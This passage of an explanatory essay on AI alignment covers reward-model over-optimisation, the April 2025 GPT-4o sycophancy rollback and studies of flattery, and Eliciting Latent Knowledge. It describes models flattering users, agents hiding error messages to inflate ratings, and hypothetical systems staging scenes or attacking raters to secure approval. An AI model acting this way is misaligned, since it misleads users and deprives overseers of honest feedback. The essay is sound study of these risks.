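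These worst-case results prove that a model with low error and high regret can exist, but not that gradient descent tends to produce one. Gao and colleagues' gradual curves suggest that the typical case is milder. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a system trained on a preference model's best estimates can fail where one trained on deliberately pessimistic estimates succeeds, provided the data cover the right cases. They also cite a 2026 model in which an agent that optimises over a large enough set of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability.

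How much harm the bad plan does depends mostly on how the system searches.

| How the system chooses | Chance that it picks the bad plan |
|---|---|
| One plan at random | 0.0001% |
| Best of 16 random plans | 0.0016% |
| Best of 30,000 random plans | 3% |
| Best of all million plans | 100% |
| Any method that stays within 1.8 nats of random choice | up to 17% |

Best-of-16 sampling can make any given plan at most 16 times as likely as it was before, no matter how bad the predictor is. This limit holds even if we don't know where the predictor's errors are, but it protects against harmful plans only if they are already rare among those the system would propose at random.

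The last row of the table, however, shows that a different method with the same divergence as best-of-16 sampling, 1.8 nats, could pick the bad plan about one time in six. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that small, well-aimed changes could greatly alter a system's behaviour while keeping KL divergence small. So a limit on KL divergence protects people less than a limit on the number of samples, even when both limits correspond to the same divergence.

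The 0.0016% chance applies to each decision, so a system that makes 1,000 decisions an hour, taking the best of 16 plans each time, would pick the bad plan about once every 63 hours. That is acceptable if the bad plan wastes a box of gloves, but too often if it does something that can't be undone. Mispredictions stay harmless when the search is weak and the system makes few decisions, or when people can notice and reverse the damage, which is the condition Christiano was mostly relying on.

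Yudkowsky would reply that weak searches can't do hard things. Suppose only one plan in 10,000 would accomplish the task. Then 16 random plans will almost never include one that works. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the system needs about 30,000 samples, and its chance of picking the bad plan rises to 3%. A better starting model would help, because if one proposal in ten were good, 16 samples would usually be enough. So it matters a lot whether a system's ability comes from proposing sensible plans or from searching through many strange ones.

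### Rare outputs with enormous scores

The predictor above overrated the bad plan by about 1, the full range of true values. Errors can be much larger where scores have no upper limit, a case Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the predicted score as the true value plus an error, and classify the error by how quickly its probability falls as its size increases. The error is light-tailed if the probability falls at least exponentially, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

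Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². Errors above 1,000 then occur in one output in a million, and average 2,000. If a system produced such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before, its average score would rise by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from its original behaviour. It could get the same 20 points by producing outputs with errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 20 would require a divergence of at least 200 nats.

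Kwa and colleagues prove that this holds for any heavy-tailed score with a finite average. A policy can always be found whose average score is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from the starting model is as small as one likes. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the starting model. The KL penalty has almost no effect on it, because it hardly ever does anything unusual. They named this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The name is a little stronger than the theorem, in which the system ends up with no real improvement over the starting model. That is a waste of effort, but not the kind of catastrophe that Yudkowsky had in mind.

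They also prove a more hopeful result. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without bound. The predictor's errors then slow the rise in true value but never reverse it.

To see which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source preference models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The best they found was so unlikely, and its score so modest, that using it 1% of the time would take about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. This is reassuring about these two models, though both are small by current standards. Developers can also cap the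 score, which rules out heavy tails.

The independence assumption is the one that fails. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, true scores should keep rising, but both Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues saw them fall. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a simpler calculation. If the score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a high score partly selects for noise but still raises the true value. They think the fall comes from outputs unlike anything in the training distribution, and give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the model learns that longer is better, and a system that maximises the score will keep adding words long after they stop helping. Such an error comes from applying a sensible rule too far, much like the Go programs' trouble with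 rings, rather than from random noise.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the outcome

Developers rarely have a gold model, so they need another way to predict which preference model will stay accurate when its score is maximised. Most use benchmarks, and *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used one. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a preference model passes if it scores the better response higher. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety.

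*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared preference models' benchmark scores with the quality of the language models trained with them. Among the highest-scoring preference models the correlation was negative, so choosing the one with the higher score tended to give a slightly worse language model. This may be partly because the leading models' scores differed little, and because developers had started to optimise for the benchmark, which would be another example of Goodhart's law.

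Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *RewardBench 2* with harder items and new prompts written by people. Preference models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new version correlate strongly with performance in use, but they acknowledge that better evaluation hasn't yet made preference models more useful in practice, and that simpler methods without a separate preference model reportedly work better in many cases.

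The format of RewardBench 2 is closer to how systems use these models. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 items in six categories, and in all but one category the model has to pick the best of four responses, which is best-of-n selection with n = 4. A model that does this well will probably also be good at picking the best of 16. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that preference models with the same error on held-out comparisons are about equally robust to optimisation, however they reached that error.

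But picking the best of four responses is a much weaker test than picking the best of a million. The five categories with four responses contain 1,763 items, or about 7,000 responses. If a preference model badly overrates one response in a million, there is a 0.7% chance that the benchmark includes such a response, and a single wrong answer would lower the model's score by less than a tenth of a point. A benchmark like this can show which preference model is better for ordinary use, where most of the gain comes from the first hundred samples. To learn how a model behaves under a much harder search, developers have to run that search and have people check the results.

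## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when people approve of the wrong thing

In over-optimisation, a preference model gives high scores to outputs that people would dislike if asked. A system can also go wrong even when its predictions are right, because people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users much more. Users who tried it before the release seemed to like it.

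### The release and the withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

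OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the model flattered users because OpenAI gave too much weight to short-term feedback. It also says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. A notice on the company's forum dates the article to 29 April.

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which score each answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and for whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also used fresher training data and changed the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

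A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total is the primary score plus w times the approval score, so the candid answer has the higher total as long as w is below 0.57. If w starts at zero and three separate changes each add 0.2 to it, the candid answer still scores higher after any one or two of them. With all three, the flattering answer scores 1.14 and the candid one 1.12, so a system that maximises the total switches to flattery, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

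OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns. It later said this was the wrong call, and promised to let such concerns block future releases even when the A/B results look good.

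### What failed

The new signal may have predicted well who would press thumbs-up. It was supposed to make answers more popular, and the trial users apparently did like them. The problem was treating a thumbs-up as evidence that an answer was good. Someone who is furious with her sister may well press the button when ChatGPT tells her she is right, and then have a worse week because of that answer.

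OpenAI also made a prediction error about a different question, which was whether people would be happy with the model once they had used it for a while. Trial users' reactions were a poor guide to that. After two days of wider use, user feedback and the company's own monitoring made the problem clear. Of the three possible targets of prediction, the buttons measured what people say now, but OpenAI had used them as a measure of what people would say if they knew more. It hasn't published the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the buttons and how much from the other changes.

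Christiano could find this partly reassuring, because the fault was an ordinary mistake that people noticed and the company reversed within days. But his pseudo-genie's spot checks wouldn't catch this kind of mistake. If a user were asked whether she liked a flattering answer, she would probably say yes, just as the pseudo-genie had predicted.

Yudkowsky's limited-task system has the same weakness, since it also relies on people's answers. OpenAI's testers helped because they answered a different kind of question. They judged the model's behaviour over many conversations, while the buttons recorded reactions to one answer at a time.

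### How much models flatter, and how much people like it

Other models had the same problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people who had answered the same requests for advice, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The community had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

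They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that disagreed with them. Those who talked to the flattering model ended up about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". But the experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from liking flattery and how much from disliking criticism.

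A later experiment suggests that criticism matters a lot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the resulting assistants. They measured accuracy separately by having a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer.

| Instructions to the assistant | Accuracy under pressure | Findings from users' ratings |
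|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than all the others |
| None | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
| Agree gently | 44.7% | No significant difference from no instructions |
| Agree even when the user is wrong | 8.7% | No significant difference from no instructions |

Users rated an assistant that gave in to pressure almost every time about as highly as one that held firm more than half the time, so a developer couldn't have spotted the problem from their ratings. The pressure test was separate from the discussions, so participants weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of a cold tone. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately and found that a warmer style didn't change how much flattery shifted people's views of their own conduct.

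In the comparisons that train preference models, people tend to favour agreeable responses, but less than many people assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between responses. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from paid raters, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

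Excluding ties, the more agreeable response in HH-RLHF won 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.36 under the Bradley–Terry formula. This advantage is small, but it gives a system that maximises the score an incentive to be agreeable in every answer, so a mild preference among raters can become a constant tendency in a model.

Much of the preference for agreement is also reasonable, since users are often right and a good answer should say so. The gap was about 14 points for valid factual claims in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The preference is troubling when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morality or other people, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So the error depends on who does the rating and what they think they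 are rating.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. This complicates efforts to align a system by giving it more information about each user, because the facts that help a model predict her views also help it tell her what she wants to hear.

Models can learn to flatter before they are trained on ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. On a measure of social flattery, the models scored 41% to 53% after learning to predict text, and 75% to 84% after also learning to imitate example answers. Preference training, which came next, raised flattery in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. This is good evidence that ratings weren't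 the main cause in these models. Ratings may still have contributed indirectly, because developers often have existing models write the example answers, and those models may have learned to flatter from ratings. The results are also consistent with OpenAI's account, in which a new signal from users changed a model that had already been through all of these stages.

Newer models may be less sycophantic. In Anthropic's automated audit, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5 (*Verbal tics in frontier language models*, 2026). The difference is small, though, and Anthropic was auditing its own models.

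### Why a slightly wrong rating might be fatal

Yudkowsky argued in a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone that errors of this kind would be lethal in a sufficiently powerful system. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online discussion, examines the argument closely. He starts from the claim that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that predicts their ratings as well as possible also predicts these errors, so it gives high scores to things that people wrongly rate highly. A system that searches hard for the highest score will then find the cases where people are most wrong. Better learning doesn't help, because the model already predicts the ratings accurately.

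One reader of the discussion gives the example of asking people how much society should be willing to spend to save one child from leukaemia. Most people will say there is no limit, but they don't behave as if they believe it, and a hospital that acted on that answer would spend its whole budget on one patient. Collecting more ratings would only make the model more certain of the wrong answer.

A model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction will make people lose a little of what they value, not their lives, if its error is small for every plan. Suppose the rating of a plan never differs from its true value by more than ε, and the system picks the plan with the highest rating. The true value of that plan is at least its rating minus ε. Its rating is at least as high as the best plan's rating, which is at least the best plan's true value minus ε. So the chosen plan is at most 2ε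 worse than the best one. If ratings on a ten-point scale are never off by more than 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2, however many plans the system searches.

The dispute is therefore about whether human ratings are wildly wrong in any situation that a system could bring about. Everyday errors are mostly mild. A person may spend 95% of a day at a theme park in queues, but the queues make up only 30% of her memories, so she rates the day too highly. The fatal cases in the discussion involve a system powerful enough to interfere with the rating process. If it has learned to aim for good ratings, it might stage the scenes the raters see, force their fingers onto the button, or fill the database with approvals.

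Eli, the doubter, objects that training would severely punish anything like this. A system would learn that hurting people is bad long before it understood in detail how the ratings worked, and it might keep that early lesson. His opponent answers that if developers test the system in a simulation, it may instead learn that real raters outside will mark it down for attacking simulated ones. Once released, it could attack the real raters, leaving no one to mark it down.

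Eli notices that his hope requires the system to generalise by just the right amount. It must generalise far enough from examples such as stabbing and shooting to avoid kinds of harm it has never seen, but not so far that it treats every example as a clue about what raters will say. His opponent concedes that the outcome depends on how much the system works by habit and how much by explicit search. They leave that question open, and the GPT-4o incident doesn't resolve it.

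Yudkowsky's premise about raters is well supported. The studies of flattery show the same kind of error in thousands of people, and the error is easy to describe and predict. But his conclusion requires much more. The system must actually aim for high ratings, search very hard for ways to get them, and be able to control the people who give them. GPT-4o could only choose words, so it could do nothing about the people who complained.

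### A camera in the vault

A system can exploit raters' mistakes without attacking anyone if the raters can't see what it has done. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu later set out the best-known version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded that year.

Researchers imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It operates complicated machinery and predicts the result of each action. A person watches the vault through a camera. To extract the system's information, the researchers add a component called a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases where the person has supplied the answer.

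The goal is a reporter that answers from the system's own knowledge of the vault, but training could also produce one that predicts what a person watching the camera would say.

| What happens | Person's answer from the camera | Reporter that uses the system's knowledge | Reporter that predicts the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
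| A thief takes it and puts a photo of it in front of the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first two cases the reporters give the same answers, so training on such cases can't distinguish them, however many there are. Adding the third case to the training data makes things worse if the label comes from the person who was fooled. Suppose thieves fooled the person in 10 of 10,000 labelled cases. The reporter that uses the system's knowledge then agrees with 99.9% of the labels, and the one that predicts the person agrees with all of them, so training would favour the wrong reporter. Even if the researchers found and removed those ten cases, both reporters would agree with all the remaining labels, and training would still not favour the right one.

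More cameras and more careful people would reduce the number of successful tricks. But the system may understand its machinery far better than those people do, and some of its actions may look harmless from every angle. A second AI system that checks the answers has the same difficulty, because it also has to learn from someone's labels what a correct check looks like.

Developers could try to make training favour one reporter over the other for a reason besides accuracy, such as needing less computation, on the theory that modelling a person watching a camera takes extra computation. But for a system that already has a good model of people, that might take less computation than translating its own knowledge into human terms. Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a method that would work even in unfavourable cases like this one, and left the problem open.

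Predicting the person's answer in every case wouldn't help here. A reporter that does so correctly predicts what she would say in every row of the table, including the row where the diamond is gone.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) mathematically model a rater who sees only part of what a system did, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the behaviour on that basis. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on such ratings leads to deceptive inflation, where the system makes its results look better than they are, or overjustification, where it does the task less well in order to make a good impression, or both.

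One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. If it hides them, a failed installation leaves the same empty log as not trying. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 3, a failed one is worth −3 because it damages the machine, and leaving the machine alone is worth 0. The installation works 40% of the time, so trying is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and the agent should leave the machine alone. It can also leave the machine alone and write a report proving that it did, which is worth −0.1. When the rater sees an empty log, she assigns some probability to a hidden failure and lowers her rating accordingly.

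| The agent's choice | True value | Rating if she suspects 10% | Rating if she suspects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine alone | 0 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
| Try, with errors visible | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Try, with errors hidden | −0.6 | 1.02 | −0.42 |
| Leave it alone and prove it | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With a trusting rater, the agent gets its best rating by trying and hiding the errors, although that is tied for the worst choice. Hiding errors still gets the best rating until her suspicion reaches about 72%. With a very suspicious rater, the agent gets its best rating by leaving the machine alone and writing the report, which wastes a little effort. The agent always predicts her ratings correctly, but they never lead it to the choice that is actually best.

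People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel are in much the same position as this rater. They see the advice, but not what the other person would say about it or how the quarrel would have gone if they had apologised. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A user who doesn't see that point of view has little reason to rate the reply lower.

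Lang and colleagues also found that trainers who know exactly what the rater saw and how she formed her beliefs can sometimes correct the ratings. When they can, the feedback determines the true value of each outcome, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. In other realistic cases, even with this knowledge, different sets of values fit all possible feedback equally well, so collecting more feedback doesn't help.

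### One behaviour, opposite goals

An obvious remedy for all these errors is to learn what mistakes people make, as well as what they choose, and correct for the mistakes. With an estimate of how much a user overrates flattery, a model can subtract the excess. But it is unclear how anyone could learn from behaviour which choices were mistakes.

Christiano made the question as easy as he could in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. Researchers have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and they must find any reasonable approximation of what she wants. The table already predicts her perfectly, so supervised learning has nothing to add, but Christiano still considered the problem wide open.

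Models are usually judged by their accuracy. By that standard, the best model of the person is the table itself, and a system that follows it will do exactly what she would do, including her mistakes. To do better than she does, it needs an account of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls that account "the main affair".

Existing methods rely on very simple assumptions about how people choose, such as that people pick at random with a bias towards better options. The Bradley–Terry formula is based on an assumption of this kind. Christiano thinks such an assumption is good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, where people know what they are doing and their mistakes are more or less random. He doesn't expect it to work for designing a city or running a company.

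In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a stronger result, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a goal and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the goal into actions. Since only the actions are visible, many combinations of goal and planner fit equally well. Take a hospital manager who always buys the cheapest gloves:

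- She wants to save money, and she always picks the option that serves her goal best.
- She wants to waste money, and she always picks the option that serves her goal worst.

Both descriptions predict every purchase she will ever make, because the option that maximises a quantity R also minimises −R. A third description, in which she has no goals and follows a list of habits, fits too. Observing more purchases can't rule out any of the three. But a system that tried to help her would order cheap gloves if it used the first description and the most expensive ones it could find if it used the second.

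When theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this doesn't solve the problem. The absurd description of the manager is hardly longer than the sensible one, since it only reverses the goal and the planner. A true description of a real person would have to include all her biases and lapses, so it would probably be much longer than either. Choosing the shortest description would tend to rule it out.

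### Assumptions that break the tie

People immediately reject the idea that the manager wants to waste money, because they already assume that others mostly try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this assumption has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. They call it a normative assumption because it determines which actions should count as mistakes.

Most preference models assume that people tend to choose what they really want and make mistakes at random. This assumption correctly rules out the possibility that the manager wants to waste money. Applied to ChatGPT, however, it wrongly implies that users who give flattery a thumbs-up want to be flattered.

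Developers could assume instead that a person's considered judgement counts for more than her first reaction. OpenAI's plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction relies on an assumption like this, and it would have helped in April 2025, when complaints came within days of the approval. But this approach fails if flattery also changes the later judgement. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became more convinced that they had been right, and they might still have been grateful for the advice a month later.

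Developers could also assume that a real preference shouldn't depend on irrelevant details. If patients accept an operation under one description of its risk and refuse it under another, at least one of those choices is a mistake. This assumption is hard to dispute, but it isn't enough to determine which choice to correct. To decide that, the developers would have to show the patients both descriptions, ask them again, and assume that the new answer is better.

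They could also treat what people say about their own mistakes as evidence. When the manager says that she ordered the wrong gloves because she was tired, it is simplest to believe her. Most of what people know about one another's goals probably rests on assumptions like this. A system can learn to apply them from examples, since people agree about many cases. But it will then miss the same mistakes that people miss. For example, the users who called a flattering model objective would have sincerely denied making any mistake.

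A commenter on Christiano's post suggests that when someone's preference is unclear, the system should do whatever leaves her most able to decide for herself, even if this satisfies her preferences less well. In the quarrel between the sisters, it might explain the other side of the story and let the user judge, though she might well give that answer a lower rating.

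## GPT-4 and moral questions: whether knowing human values was the hard part

A model can learn from the moral judgements people express in words, as well as from their purchases or ratings. An early attempt was Delphi, a model that predicts how people would judge a short description of behaviour. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). On descriptions it hadn't seen, Delphi predicted the judgement correctly 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model without this training.

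Delphi handled small changes in context well. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. But Jiang and colleagues concede that it had pervasive biases and inconsistencies. Their public demo drew over four million questions. If Delphi had been as accurate on those as on its test, it would have got about 290,000 wrong. Visitors could also ask about things very different from the training examples.

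*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the Delphi project, argues that even a better model of the same kind would at best match a poll of the people who labeled its data. Most of Delphi's labelers were educated Americans, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as half of the philosopher John Rawls's method, in which people collect common moral opinions and test them against principles that can overrule them. Delphi only collects the opinions, so it predicts what people say now.

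### Barnett's argument

By 2023 GPT-4 was answering moral questions sensibly, although OpenAI had built it for general use. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thought this should make some people more optimistic. His essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* is about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mainly Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. They had warned for years that it is hard to tell a machine what to value. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for his mother to get far away from the centre of a building, and the machine throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares gave the example of the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

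Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from value identification, which means having a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A machine could understand values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing. With such a function, developers could judge any outcome and, in principle, connect the function to a system that searches for outcomes with high scores. Barnett thinks GPT-4 is well on the way to being this kind of function. It gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally does what people mean instead of what they literally say.

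He concludes that MIRI expected two hard problems, identifying human values and making a system care about them, and that the first has turned out easier than MIRI said. He doesn't claim that anyone has completely solved it or that GPT-4 cares about human values, and in the comments he said he was unsure how hard it is to make a system care. He also doesn't claim that MIRI expected AI systems to misunderstand human values, and he asks readers to remember this above everything else in the essay.

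Barnett's evidence about MIRI's old views is fairly good. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he separated choosing the right objective from getting a machine to pursue it, and treated both as unsolved. Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to master language only just before they matched humans in general ability, which would have been too late to help. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect language ability like that of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

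Barnett thinks the function only has to match an ordinary person's judgement, and that this was the standard in Yudkowsky's essay about the mother, which says that a finite description would cover every judgement you would make. In a later essay, Yudkowsky said he wasn't asking for exact human values, only for a system that wouldn't take everyone apart. GPT-4 can identify taking everyone apart as bad, as Christiano expected of even a crude predictor, so a catastrophe that blatant would have to come from something other than ignorance of what people want.

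### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that anyone who thought he had expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding humans should go back and start again. Barnett replied, correctly, that he had never attributed that view to Yudkowsky. Soares pointed to the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he wrote that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended".

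Soares had another reply that does address Barnett's claim. He said the hard part of specifying values is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and was never answering questions like what to do if Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. GPT-4 can answer that you should call for help. People can easily judge the few options in that question, but a system that searches for the best possible future will consider options that nobody has ever judged. Soares recalled an old example of Yudkowsky's, in which a machine is unsure whether its goal is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up. It can test this by making something that looks good but isn't, and if people rate it highly, it concludes that its goal is the thumbs-up.

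Barnett asked Soares to predict something that people can do in specifying values and that models still wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares said that ordinary people can't single out such concepts either, at least not directly or in a form that a superintelligent optimiser could use. Careful people might do it indirectly, by having the machine work out what they would want. He then suggested a test, which he considered only loosely relevant, in which a model trained on nothing written after 1990 is asked what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with the indirect approaches that Yudkowsky, Christiano and others have since proposed. The test mostly measures originality, and nearly everyone alive in 1990 would have failed it, so the two never found a prediction that would settle their disagreement.

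Soares also warned against relying on the model to work out what people would want on reflection. Small flaws in its picture of how people reflect could compound into large differences in what it aims for, so he would rather point a superintelligence at a careful person than at a model's idea of one. Yudkowsky had much the same worry in 2015 about a pseudo-genie that predicts its manager's answers.

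Someone else in the thread summarised Barnett's view as saying that a program can now learn what is good with one short instruction that queries GPT. A critic answered that a program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up, and that nobody thinks this solves alignment. Another reader thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model inside the system can use all the information the system has.

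The phone call is more useful than the critic acknowledged, because almost any stranger would veto throwing the mother out of the building, and Yudkowsky's own limited-task system depends on describing its plans to people. But neither the stranger nor the language model can make the system place the call or obey the answer.

### Four claims about the same model

The claim that a model such as GPT-4 "knows human values" can mean at least four different things, which causes much of the confusion.

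| Claim | Barnett | His critics |
|---|---|---|
| The model contains knowledge of what people value | Yes | Yes, and they always expected this of advanced AI |
| People can read the knowledge out by asking | Yes, nearly as well as from a person | Yes, on questions that people can easily judge |
| The answers are safe to maximise | Close to good enough, if they match a person's | No, and an ordinary person's answers aren't either |
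| The system acts on the knowledge | Chat models largely do | Good behaviour in weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones |

Barnett's evidence best supports the claim that people can learn what a model knows about human values by asking it. A system that answers moral questions on request, years before it could be dangerous, is more useful than one whose understanding is accessible only once it is superhuman. Delphi's 92.8% supports the same claim for short descriptions of everyday behaviour. Soares's reply is about maximising the answers. It doesn't refute Barnett's observation, but Soares denies that the observation solves the problem MIRI had in mind.

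MIRI's old slogan, "the genie knows but doesn't care", seems to be about whether the system acts on what it knows. But in Barnett's reading of Bensinger's essay of that title, the genie cares a great deal about the function its designers gave it, and ignores only what they meant by it. If so, a better function would help a lot, and GPT-4's answers might supply one. Those answers would help much less if training can't reliably make a system pursue any function its designers choose. Soares says that this difficulty with training is most of the problem.

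The over-optimised summaries are the best evidence about whether GPT-4's moral answers are safe to maximise. A language model that gives moral verdicts is also a learned predictor, so an extensive search for highly rated options could exploit its errors in the same way. Even a perfect copy of an ordinary person's judgement would carry this danger, because people make systematic errors too.

### Pointing to values inside a model

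In an earlier online debate about GPT-3, one participant argued that supervised learning can't find human values even in a model that contains them. He imagined a model that predicts everything people do by simulating them at the level of basic physics. Their values would be somewhere in the model, but no part of it would be marked "values". Someone would have to find them, and supervised learning doesn't help because it only rewards predicting the labels. A label comes from a physical process in which, for example, a tired person skims a question and clicks a button. A model of that process will predict the labels better than a model of what the person values, so with enough computing power, training should favour the model of the process. The reporter that predicts what someone watching the camera would say is an example of the same problem.

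His opponent objected that the same argument applies to photographs of koalas, yet networks learn to recognise animals well, and a network that has learned about other animals can be taught about koalas fairly easily. He suggested looking for cases where different versions of a concept disagree and asking people about those, or acting only where all the versions agree.

The first participant accepted the comparison with koalas. He said present networks rely on concepts like "koala" because they don't have the computing power to model the labelling process in detail, and that nobody knows how much that would take. He also thought human values were harder to locate than animals, because a model needs a notion of a person and then of that person wanting things.

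The argument shows that predictive accuracy alone can't identify values, but training might still learn the right function because of something else, such as a preference for simple functions. The opponent's first remedy works when people can judge the disputed cases. When they can't, a sensible fallback is to act only where every version agrees, which resembles the safety margin Christiano wanted around catastrophe.

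GPT-4 learned most of what it knows by predicting text, and further training taught it to give answers that people rate highly. Neither step requires it to distinguish what is good from what people would call good. Barnett can therefore be right that people can learn human judgements from GPT-4, even if supervised learning never identifies the values behind those judgements. This is a reason to doubt that anyone should treat GPT-4's answers as a target to maximise.

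### How closely models match people's moral judgements

Recent models agree well with people on moral questions that have a clear majority answer. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that several models agreed with the majority of human annotators more than 90% of the time on questions of commonsense morality. People agreed with one another on 88.1% of verdicts overall, and the most capable models agreed with one another on 91.2%. The paper's chance-corrected figures imply that guessing would produce about 51% agreement.

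The models agree with each other more than people do, which is a problem for anyone who wants one model to check another. If two models have the same blind spot, both will approve a plan with a flaw that one of two human reviewers might have noticed, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the plan is sound.

In other results, a larger model did better on one kind of moral question but not on another. Gemma 12B, a small open model, scored only 50.5% on questions about utilitarian reasoning, while a larger model from the same family did well. Both scored 88% on questions about virtue.

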